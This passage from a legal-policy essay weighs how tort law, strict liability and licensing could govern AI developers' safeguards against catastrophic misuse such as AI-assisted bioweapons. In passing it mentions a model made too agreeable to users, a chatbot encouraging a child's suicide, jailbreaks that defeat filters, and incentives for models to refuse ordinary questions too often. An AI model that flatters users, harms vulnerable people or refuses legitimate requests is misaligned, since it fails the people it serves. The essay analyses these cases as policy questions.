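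The share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. Righetti assumed that 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience would try each year, based on past cases, comparable events in other fields and expert judgement. His 90 percent range for the yearly chance with AI help runs from 0.15 to 12.75 percent. Eleven reviewers gave a slightly lower median, 0.6 percent, but they had read his draft first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

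A cheap filter could pass the risk-benefit test despite this uncertainty. If Righetti had overestimated the added harm a hundredfold, the harm would still be 1 billion dollars a year. A model responsible for only 1 percent of that would cause 10 million dollars of expected harm, and the illustrative filter would prevent 8 million of it at a cost of 5 million. But this depends on the AI having the capability he imagined, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices found nothing like it.

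The same value per life would also lower the thresholds. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would count as a loss of $875 billion, so the filter would be worth its cost at a yearly chance of about 1 in 140,000, well below the range in the survey by Parry and colleagues. But their forecasts also covered laboratory leaks and attacks without AI. On their median forecast, the filter would be worth its cost if the model accounted for more than about 1/400 of the risk, while on the low forecast of 1 in 20,000, the model would have to account for about a seventh. With losses this large, lawyers would argue more about how much one model added to the risk and less about whether a disaster was likely.

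The formula becomes almost useless when the possible losses are still larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that avoiding a 10 percent risk of immediate human extinction would be worth at least 70 percent of yearly consumption. A jury that accepted such a figure could justify nearly any safeguard, however wasteful.

### One safeguard can make another too expensive

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on which other safeguards the model already has. Suppose a model with no safeguards causes an expected loss of 100 million dollars a year, which could mean a 1 percent chance of losing 10 billion or a 0.1 percent chance of losing 100 billion. Capability removal costs 30 million dollars a year and halves whatever risk remains. The table shows capability removal combined with the filter. All its figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year.

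| Safeguards | Cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Capability removal | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 35 | 10 | 45 |

On a hosted model that already has the filter, removal costs 30 million dollars and saves only 10 million, so it fails the test. On an open-weight model, where an attacker can leave out the filter, removal costs the same but saves 50 million, so it passes. A court therefore cannot decide for all models at once whether removal is a reasonable alternative design. For removal to be worth its cost, the model's expected loss without any safeguards would have to exceed 300 million dollars if the filter is in place, or 60 million if it is not.

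The table also shows the cost of publishing the weights. The best hosted design costs 25 million dollars in total, and the best open-weight design costs 80 million. If a court accepted the two as versions of the same product, the developer would have to show that open release brought at least 55 million dollars a year in extra benefits, such as outside research, privacy and competition.

Safeguards may overlap more in practice than they do in this calculation. The people who get past a filter are probably more skilled than average, and skilled people are also the most likely to restore knowledge that a developer removed. If so, removing the knowledge would cut the remaining risk by less than half.

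The result also depends on other people's precautions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With that same AI capability, it fell to 0.4 percent if governments required closed weights, DNA suppliers had to check customers and orders, and AI companies added protection against jailbreaks. By these estimates, the measures together would remove almost nine tenths of the added risk. But no developer can make every DNA supplier check its customers. If governments did so, a developer's filter would have less risk left to remove, and an expensive filter that once passed the test might fail it.

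### Benefits that go to other people

The legitimate use that a filter blocks counts against it, and that use may be worth more than customers would pay for it. For example, a needless refusal may harm future patients more than the vaccine researcher who loses an afternoon to it. Ramakrishnan argues that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to produce benefits that its maker cannot charge for. If a company pays for all the harm from such a technology but collects only part of the benefit, it will restrict the technology too much.

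His example is a question about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. The developer might also prefer business customers to members of the public, since some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems.

The risk-utility test can count these benefits, because Wade's first factor includes a product's usefulness to the public as well as to its user. In the filter example, suppose 1 million of the 5 million dollars pays for computing and 4 million is what users lose. If other people lose three dollars for every dollar that users lose, the full cost is 17 million dollars. The illustrative thresholds then become about 1 in 470 and 1 in 4,700, which is a large change but still small compared with the disagreement over p.

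Shavell and Weil would instead keep liability strict and subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular question. A company with a large grant would still save money by refusing to discuss doses. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would help, and running it would take great expertise. His reply is persuasive, but the problem is smaller under a test that already counts what people lose from each refusal.

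Jurors should count harm to outsiders as fully as harm to users. Ramakrishnan notes that car companies often favour passengers over pedestrians, and he expects AI developers to favour their users in the same way. If a developer trains an open-weight model not to help cause a pandemic, biologists who use it lose something, while most of the people it protects are not customers. A jury that considered only customers would count nearly all of that loss and very little of the benefit.

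### Models that are already available

The developer could also argue that its filter would have achieved little because the attacker could have used another model. If 70 percent of attackers would switch to an equally capable open-weight model, the filter would prevent 24 percent of the risk instead of 80 percent, and the illustrative thresholds would rise to about 1 in 480 and 1 in 4,800.

This argument is reasonable for one company but can lead to a bad result for an industry. For example, five developers might have equally capable models, no filters and a combined expected loss of 100 million dollars a year. If one of them spends 5 million dollars on a filter, attackers move to the other four and the filter prevents almost no harm. If all five add filters, they spend 25 million dollars and prevent 80 million dollars of harm. Each company can truthfully say that its own filter would prevent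 almost no harm, but only because the others have not added theirs.

A court could treat this argument as *Kim* treated industry custom and measure each filter's benefit as if the rivals had also taken reasonable precautions. It should not extend that assumption to weights that are already public, because those copies limit what a new filter can achieve.

The balance of risks and benefits for a single model may change over time. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan suggests that once such models are common, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, though he regards this as an open question. A filter's benefits could therefore have outweighed its drawbacks when the developer released the model, even if the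 filter made no difference to an attack a year later.

### Can a capability stand in for a probability?

If nobody can estimate p, a court or regulator might rely on proof that the model has a dangerous capability. The forecasts suggest that risk rises with capability, but not in proportion. In Righetti's scenario, eleven times as many capable people produced seven times the risk. Parry and colleagues asked how likely an outbreak would be if a future laboratory trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median forecast rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold higher success rate only about doubled the risk.

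Forecasters have also misjudged capabilities in both directions. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, and only 5.2 percent did. A high score on a written test is therefore a poor substitute for p, and a trial in which people do the physical work is a better one.

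A demonstrated capability may still be enough to justify a cheap precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who accepts "a large margin of safety" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. He also wants regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve their aim. For a frontier model, the capability would establish the need for some safeguard, and cost would help determine which one.

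The article contrasts this with the view of John McGinnis, a law professor who sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential risks because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. This is a serious objection to a ban or a long delay, but a much weaker one to a $5 million filter that leaves nearly all of the model's uses intact.

### Who loses when nobody knows

When the plausible values of p lie on both sides of the threshold, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. As with the saw guard, the developer would probably lose in California and win under section 2(b).

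The outcome also depends on how jurors handle uncertainty. Say they find it equally likely that p is 1 in 100 or 1 in 20,000, and that the catastrophe would cost 10 billion dollars. If they average the two probabilities, p is about 1 in 200, and the filter would prevent 40 million dollars of expected harm at a cost of 5 million. But if the plaintiff must prove that p was more likely than not above 1 in 1,600, the plaintiff loses because the evidence is evenly balanced. California's jury instruction does not explain what to do when experts disagree about how likely the harm was.

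Averaging makes more sense for a safety decision, because a developer has to choose before anyone knows which expert is right. But it gives great weight to the expert with the highest estimate. If nine experts said 1 in 20,000 and one said 1 in 100, the average would be about 1 in 960, still high enough to require the filter. Judges would need to examine that expert's methods closely.

### Shifting the burden once a capability is shown

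A new rule could require the plaintiff to prove that the model had a dangerous capability at release, that the capability contributed to the injury, and that a specific safeguard was available. The burden would then shift to the developer to prove that the safeguard was not worth its cost. The rule would change little in California, where *Barker* already shifts the burden without proof of a dangerous capability. It would matter more in states that follow section 2(b). A regulator could also apply a version of the rule before anyone was hurt.

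Courts have shifted the burden of proof in related situations. Ramakrishnan cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required, and nobody saw them drown. California's supreme court made the owners prove that their failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that kept no logs of dangerous requests would be in a similar position, although *Haft* concerned causation, not the weighing of risks and benefits.

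The best reason for the rule is the one Tobriner gave in *Barker*, that the maker has most of the evidence about safer designs. But a developer knows much less about how many people want to start an epidemic. The rule would make the developer bear that uncertainty without being able to resolve it, and the justification would have to be that the developer chose to release the model.

The rule would also have to cover capabilities that reasonable testing would have revealed. Otherwise, a developer could keep the burden on the plaintiff by not testing.

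### The objection from hindsight

After a catastrophe, jurors may think that it was always likely. That reaction is partly sound. If 1 in 100 and 1 in 20,000 seemed equally plausible beforehand as estimates of its probability, the catastrophe makes the higher estimate 200 times as plausible as the lower. But the developer did not have that evidence when it released the model. *Barker* allows jurors to use hindsight anyway, but section 2(b) does not.

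A burden that depended on capability would help a little, because evaluations usually predate the injury, but jurors could still read too much into them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. After an attack, jurors might take that expression of uncertainty as an admission that it had.

Legislators could reduce this problem by defining the capability in advance. Righetti's definition for laboratory help, for example, requires a controlled trial in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. That is far clearer than "dangerous", but a developer could not run such a trial before every release. A practical rule would also need quicker tests, which would produce more mistakes.

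### The objection from excessive caution

Developers who bear the burden of proof may add safeguards that do more harm than good. How often they would do so depends on the safeguard's price. If a catastrophe would cost 10 billion dollars, a developer without the 5-million-dollar filter would have to prove that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,600, which it could hardly do. If the plaintiff instead proposed an equally effective safeguard costing 500 million dollars a year, the developer would only have to show that the chance was below 1 in 16. Even the high end of the range in the survey by Parry and colleagues, 1 in 100, is below that threshold. The rule would therefore require cheap safeguards and usually leave expensive ones optional.

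This protection weakens as the possible loss grows. For a loss of 100 billion dollars, the threshold for the expensive safeguard falls to 1 in 160, and the developer could not be confident of winning. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate, would raise the loss to about 22 trillion dollars and lower the threshold to about 1 in 35,000. Developers would then have good reason to withhold useful abilities unless courts also let them show how little of the risk their own model added.

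Deciding which capabilities count would also be difficult. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between them, only different degrees of risk. He is criticising proposals for strict liability, but the difficulty applies here too. A mistake would matter less under this rule, because a developer whose coding assistant was wrongly included could still win by showing that the proposed filter would block too much ordinary programming.

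## Would another legal standard work better?

Under the design defect test, courts compare a product with a safer version of it. The test does not cover a model the developer never sold, and courts applying it seldom consider whether the developer should have released any version at all. Negligence, strict liability for dangerous activities and official approval before release each address at least one of these problems.

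### The case for negligence

Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability want a standard other than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose models. Negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to those developers already.

Negligence has the great advantage of breadth. Besides stolen weights and internal use, it covers a developer that carelessly gives a dangerous model to the wrong customer. A design defect claim could fail in that case because the model may have no defect. In a negligence case, a jury can consider everything that led to the release, including the tests, the security and the choice of customers, as well as the monitoring afterwards. It can also count harms and benefits to everyone, whereas product law focuses particularly on consumers. Ramakrishnan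 argues that more specialised rules are built around a particular kind of thing or activity, while one model can serve as a tool, a speaker and an agent.

Negligence also has gaps, because it mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, existing law will often give the customer no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes a large extension of the law, in which courts would recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

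The plaintiff must also prove what the developer did wrong, which costs money and lowers the value of a settlement. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour when the model has clearly malfunctioned. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court could reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

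A test based on whether the model malfunctioned would help the family of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, but it would help a poisoner's victim less. A model that correctly explains how to make a toxin has not obviously malfunctioned. The victim's lawyers would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have added a filter, so they would need much the same evidence as in a design case.

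### When taking care is not enough

Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. The law treats blasting with dynamite the same way, because both activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* would apply this form of strict liability to frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar proposal.

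Weil's best argument concerns the decision to release a model at all. A court applying negligence usually looks for a precaution that the developer skipped. If the developer skipped none, it owes nothing for the harm that remains. The design defect test has the same limit, because courts use it to compare a saw that has a guard with one that doesn't, without considering whether the saw should have been sold at all.

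Suppose a developer has added every safeguard worth its cost, and its model still causes $80 million of expected harm a year while earning $50 million in profit. Under negligence or the risk-utility test, the developer would probably owe nothing and would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $30 million a year, so it would withhold the model until it found a better safeguard.

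Ramakrishnan's reply concerns the benefits that a developer cannot charge for. If the model also brought $100 million a year in benefits to people who paid nothing, releasing it would leave society $70 million better off, but strict liability would still keep it off the market. Withholding the model would be right only if those benefits were below $30 million.

Nobody can measure such benefits precisely, so the disagreement is partly about facts. Ramakrishnan's reply is persuasive for an ordinary chatbot, which helps many people in small ways. It is weaker for an ability that few people need but could kill thousands, such as detailed help with making a virus.

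Courts would probably hesitate to go as far as Weil wants. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Judges rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. They also usually refuse to apply the doctrine to a manufacturer that has already sold the dangerous object, which would be a serious obstacle in a case about published weights. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

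A legislature could impose strict liability instead, and the idea has gained support. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, connects the growing support with recent incidents involving AI agents. He also warns that strict liability might not work, could limit open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several U.S. senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models.

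Strict liability alone would not solve the problem of a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for. Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, therefore adds compulsory insurance and wider use of punitive damages. Courts could use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge a company for the risk of such a catastrophe.

The punitive damages might be enormous. Suppose each incident costs 10 million dollars, and 1 in 1,000 such incidents would turn into a trillion-dollar catastrophe. A developer worth 100 billion dollars could not pay the other 900 billion, so a court would have to add about 900 million dollars to each award, which is 90 times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards much more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional.

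Insurance also has limits, because insurers normally insist on a cap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a narrower scheme, in which developers would be strictly liable for a small class of catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. That limit, like the cap for nuclear operators, would weaken the incentive Weil wants to create.

Weil (2026) continues the argument in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calling for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan agrees that liability under current law is inadequate, but his main remedy is regulation before release.

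### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's permission before it develops or releases certain models. The authority can act without waiting for an injury, tracing its cause or considering whether the company could pay for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that if liability is the only restraint, the company that most underestimates its model's danger will be the keenest to release it. Under licensing, the decision also depends on the authority's judgement.

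*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licensing the individual engineers who build commercial AI, much as doctors need a licence to practise. Engineers with their own professional standards might resist an employer who wanted to cut corners. But licensing them would not establish whether a particular model was safe to release.

The law could instead require a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator must identify the main hazards and explain how it controls them, and the regulator can reject the argument. An AI developer would have to explain why its tests, filters and security were good enough, instead of completing a fixed list of checks.

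British safety law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard for "good enough" that is close to the risk-utility test. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed in a roadway collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only by proving that the burden of taking it was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

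This makes expensive safeguards easier to justify. In the earlier example of a hosted model that already had a filter, removing dangerous knowledge cost 30 million dollars a year and prevented 10 million dollars of harm. Hand's formula would not require the removal, but the developer would have to do it if "grossly disproportionate" meant costing more than five times the harm prevented.

Engineers know much more about how pipes and valves fail than about how a frontier model might. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that AI can act in ways nobody intended even after its developer has taken every available measure, whereas dynamite does harm within predictable limits. It concludes that a plaintiff may be unable to identify a design defect. A developer writing a safety case for a licence would face the same difficulty. But if nobody can show that the model is safe,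 the developer does not get the licence, whereas in a design defect case the plaintiff may lose.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that regulators can do this well. He argues that they cannot gather enough information about a fast-moving technology, and that large companies tend to shape the rules meant for them. Rulemaking has also become so slow that agencies avoid updating old rules and rely on informal guidance instead. He would rely mostly on general laws on injury, contract, fraud and crime.

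His historical examples, which include the printing press, elevators and comic books, are good evidence that people often overreact to new technology, but weaker evidence about a technology that might cause a disaster before courts have decided many cases. His warning about large companies is harder to dismiss, because only a few firms understand frontier models well enough to advise a regulator.

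### Judges, juries and technical standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, faults the courts, which critics of regulation tend to trust. He argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that nobody has settled what standard of care a software developer owes. He points out that American judges, juries and scholars built most of strict liability without a legislative vote, and that the limits they set gradually eroded. He also complains of "casino dynamics", in which a few lucky litigants win huge sums.

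In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend, and that a small developer might struggle to follow dozens of different state laws. He wants Congress to set uniform rules. Weil answers in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that blocking state law before federal rules exist would leave a gap in the law.

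Inconsistent verdicts are a problem in design defect cases. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police officer's car slid sideways into a steel pole, which tore deep into the car and left him quadriplegic. His experts proposed a more rigid frame. Chrysler answered that a flexible body protects people better in most crashes because it absorbs the impact. The federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict for the officer, but with obvious unease, noting that another jury might hold Chrysler liable for making a car too rigid.

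Chatbot developers could end up in the same position. One jury might penalise OpenAI for answering a suicidal teenager, and another might penalise it for withholding medical information from a frightened patient. Winning one case doesn't protect the design in the next. If each jury had a 20 percent chance of finding a filter inadequate, a developer facing ten separate suits would have an 89 percent chance of losing at least one.

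Courts are also slow. The California Supreme Court did not rule on William Kim's 2005 pickup until 2018. At that pace, a ruling on GPT-4o could clarify the law but would come too late to improve the model.

Courts can still be useful. Jurors in a design case only have to decide whether one proposed safeguard was worth having, not write a standard for the industry. Experts from both sides help them, and juries already make such decisions about cars and medicines. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. However, independent experts may be hard to find because many experts have ties to the developers, as outside evaluators do.

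Strict liability would avoid much of the problem of courts setting technical standards. If a developer had to pay for harm however careful it had been, no jury would need to decide which filter was reasonable. The developer, which knows the technology best, would choose its own safeguards. Objections to courts setting technical standards therefore apply more to negligence and design defect claims than to Weil's strict liability proposal.

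Ball would prefer to protect developers from lawsuits if they accept a central regulator or follow an industry body's best practices. He also suggests contracts in which AI systems negotiate how a developer and its business customers share risk. Those contracts could promise payments to injured outsiders, but the outsiders would have no part in the bargaining. Ball accepts that such contracts would not suit catastrophes. He doubts that liability does much to prevent them either, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs.

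### The American Law Institute's project

Courts may eventually get help from the American Law Institute, whose Restatements shaped the design defect test. In October 2024, its Council approved a project on civil liability for AI. The project will produce Principles, not a Restatement, because there are too few decided cases to restate. The institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project will concentrate on bodily injury and property damage, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent would fall outside it.

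As of December 2026, the American Law Institute has not published its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It scheduled meetings on drafts for 26 June and 30 October, but it shares the project's documents only with members and participants. The public material is mainly descriptions of the project and articles by people involved in it, which do not necessarily represent the Institute's position.

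Those articles suggest that agreement may take time. Of the two reporters leading the drafting, Geistfeld wants to revive a form of strict product liability based on what informed consumers expect, while Ramakrishnan wants to rely mainly on negligence. They agree in part, since Geistfeld has also criticised broad strict liability for ignoring how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. The participants include Sharkey, several judges, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

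### Drugs, devices and a second look in court

American law already combines official review with lawsuits for some dangerous products. Before a company can sell a new drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence from clinical trials. Patients who are later injured by the drug can often sue. Sharkey recommends a similar combination for AI.

Sharkey argues that lawsuits produce information the FDA lacks. A clinical trial cannot show how a drug will affect everyone who eventually takes it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to keep studying the drug, and the company can then report what it learns to the FDA, which may impose new requirements. Sharkey quotes the U.S. Supreme Court as saying that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. On her view, an AI developer could not test a model once, file the results and ignore what users discovered afterwards.

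Lawsuits would be most useful to a regulator for learning about harms that happen often. Suits over suicides or bad medical advice could reveal weaknesses that the regulator had missed, but they would reveal little about a pandemic that had not happened yet. For the rarest and worst harms, the regulator would have to rely on evaluations, reports of near misses and its own judgement.

Medical device law also shows how official approval can end lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's state-law claims because the device had passed the FDA's most rigorous review. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, a musician who lost her arm after an injection could sue over the drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved its label. Legislators writing an AI statute would have to choose whether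 official approval bars such claims.

### What a regulator would gain and lose

The FDA can approve a drug whose benefits outweigh its risks even if a safer drug exists, so it does not usually ask the central question in a design defect case, which is whether a safer design was available. It came closer to asking this when it refused to approve copies of the old, easily crushed OxyContin, because a version that was harder to misuse was already on sale.

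For every frontier model, an AI regulator could ask whether a safer design was available at acceptable cost. Before release, the developer would describe the safeguards it had considered, such as a stronger filter, restricted access or removing an ability. It would test each one against the same attacks and explain why it rejected any that worked. The regulator could refuse permission to release the model if a rejected design would have been safer at acceptable cost. If someone was later hurt, a court would ask the same question, with the developer's submission to the regulator as evidence.

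The regulator would have a standard that requires more than "follow your own framework", which is roughly what California requires now. Comparing designs would often be easier for the regulator than predicting catastrophes. It could also require the same filter from every developer under its authority, which would largely answer the argument that attackers would switch to a rival's model. Injured people would have a record of the alternative designs, provided the court could obtain it.

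But the test assumes that some version of the product will be sold. If every feasible design left a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, the test would give the regulator no reason to reject the best one. Courts have the rarely used exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, but a regulator would need something firmer, such as a maximum level of remaining risk. It would then have to estimate the probabilities that comparing designs had helped it avoid estimating.

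A design defect test applied before release would also lose the limits that an injury provides. In court, the plaintiff proposes one or two changes that might have prevented a particular accident, but before release people can always think of another safeguard or another way for the model to do harm. Even if the statute listed the capabilities that matter, the regulator would still have to decide which alternative designs to test.

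Approval would also take time. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months, which is longer than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. A quicker review of changes to an approved model would help, but a small update can sometimes have large effects, as OpenAI found when it made GPT-4o too agreeable. A regulator's mistakes would also spread further than a jury's, because every developer would have to install a bad filter if the regulator required one.

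The remaining choice is how much protection from liability approval should give. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes a proposal in which certified companies would escape most litigation, while companies with uncertified AI would be strictly liable. This would encourage developers to apply for certification, but it would leave an injured person with little recourse if the regulator had made a mistake. Existing law gives developers far less protection, since complying with a safety rule is normally only evidence in their favour.

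A middle course would protect a developer only against claims about risks that the regulator had examined with full information. Suppose the regulator approved a model's filter in March, and in June the developer learned of a jailbreak that defeated it. If the developer ran the model on its own servers and had still done nothing when someone was poisoned in December, the approval should not protect the developer. A jury could compare the December filter with the one the developer could have installed in June. If the model were open-weight, the developer could not have replaced copies already downloaded, so the regulator's decision before release would matter far more.
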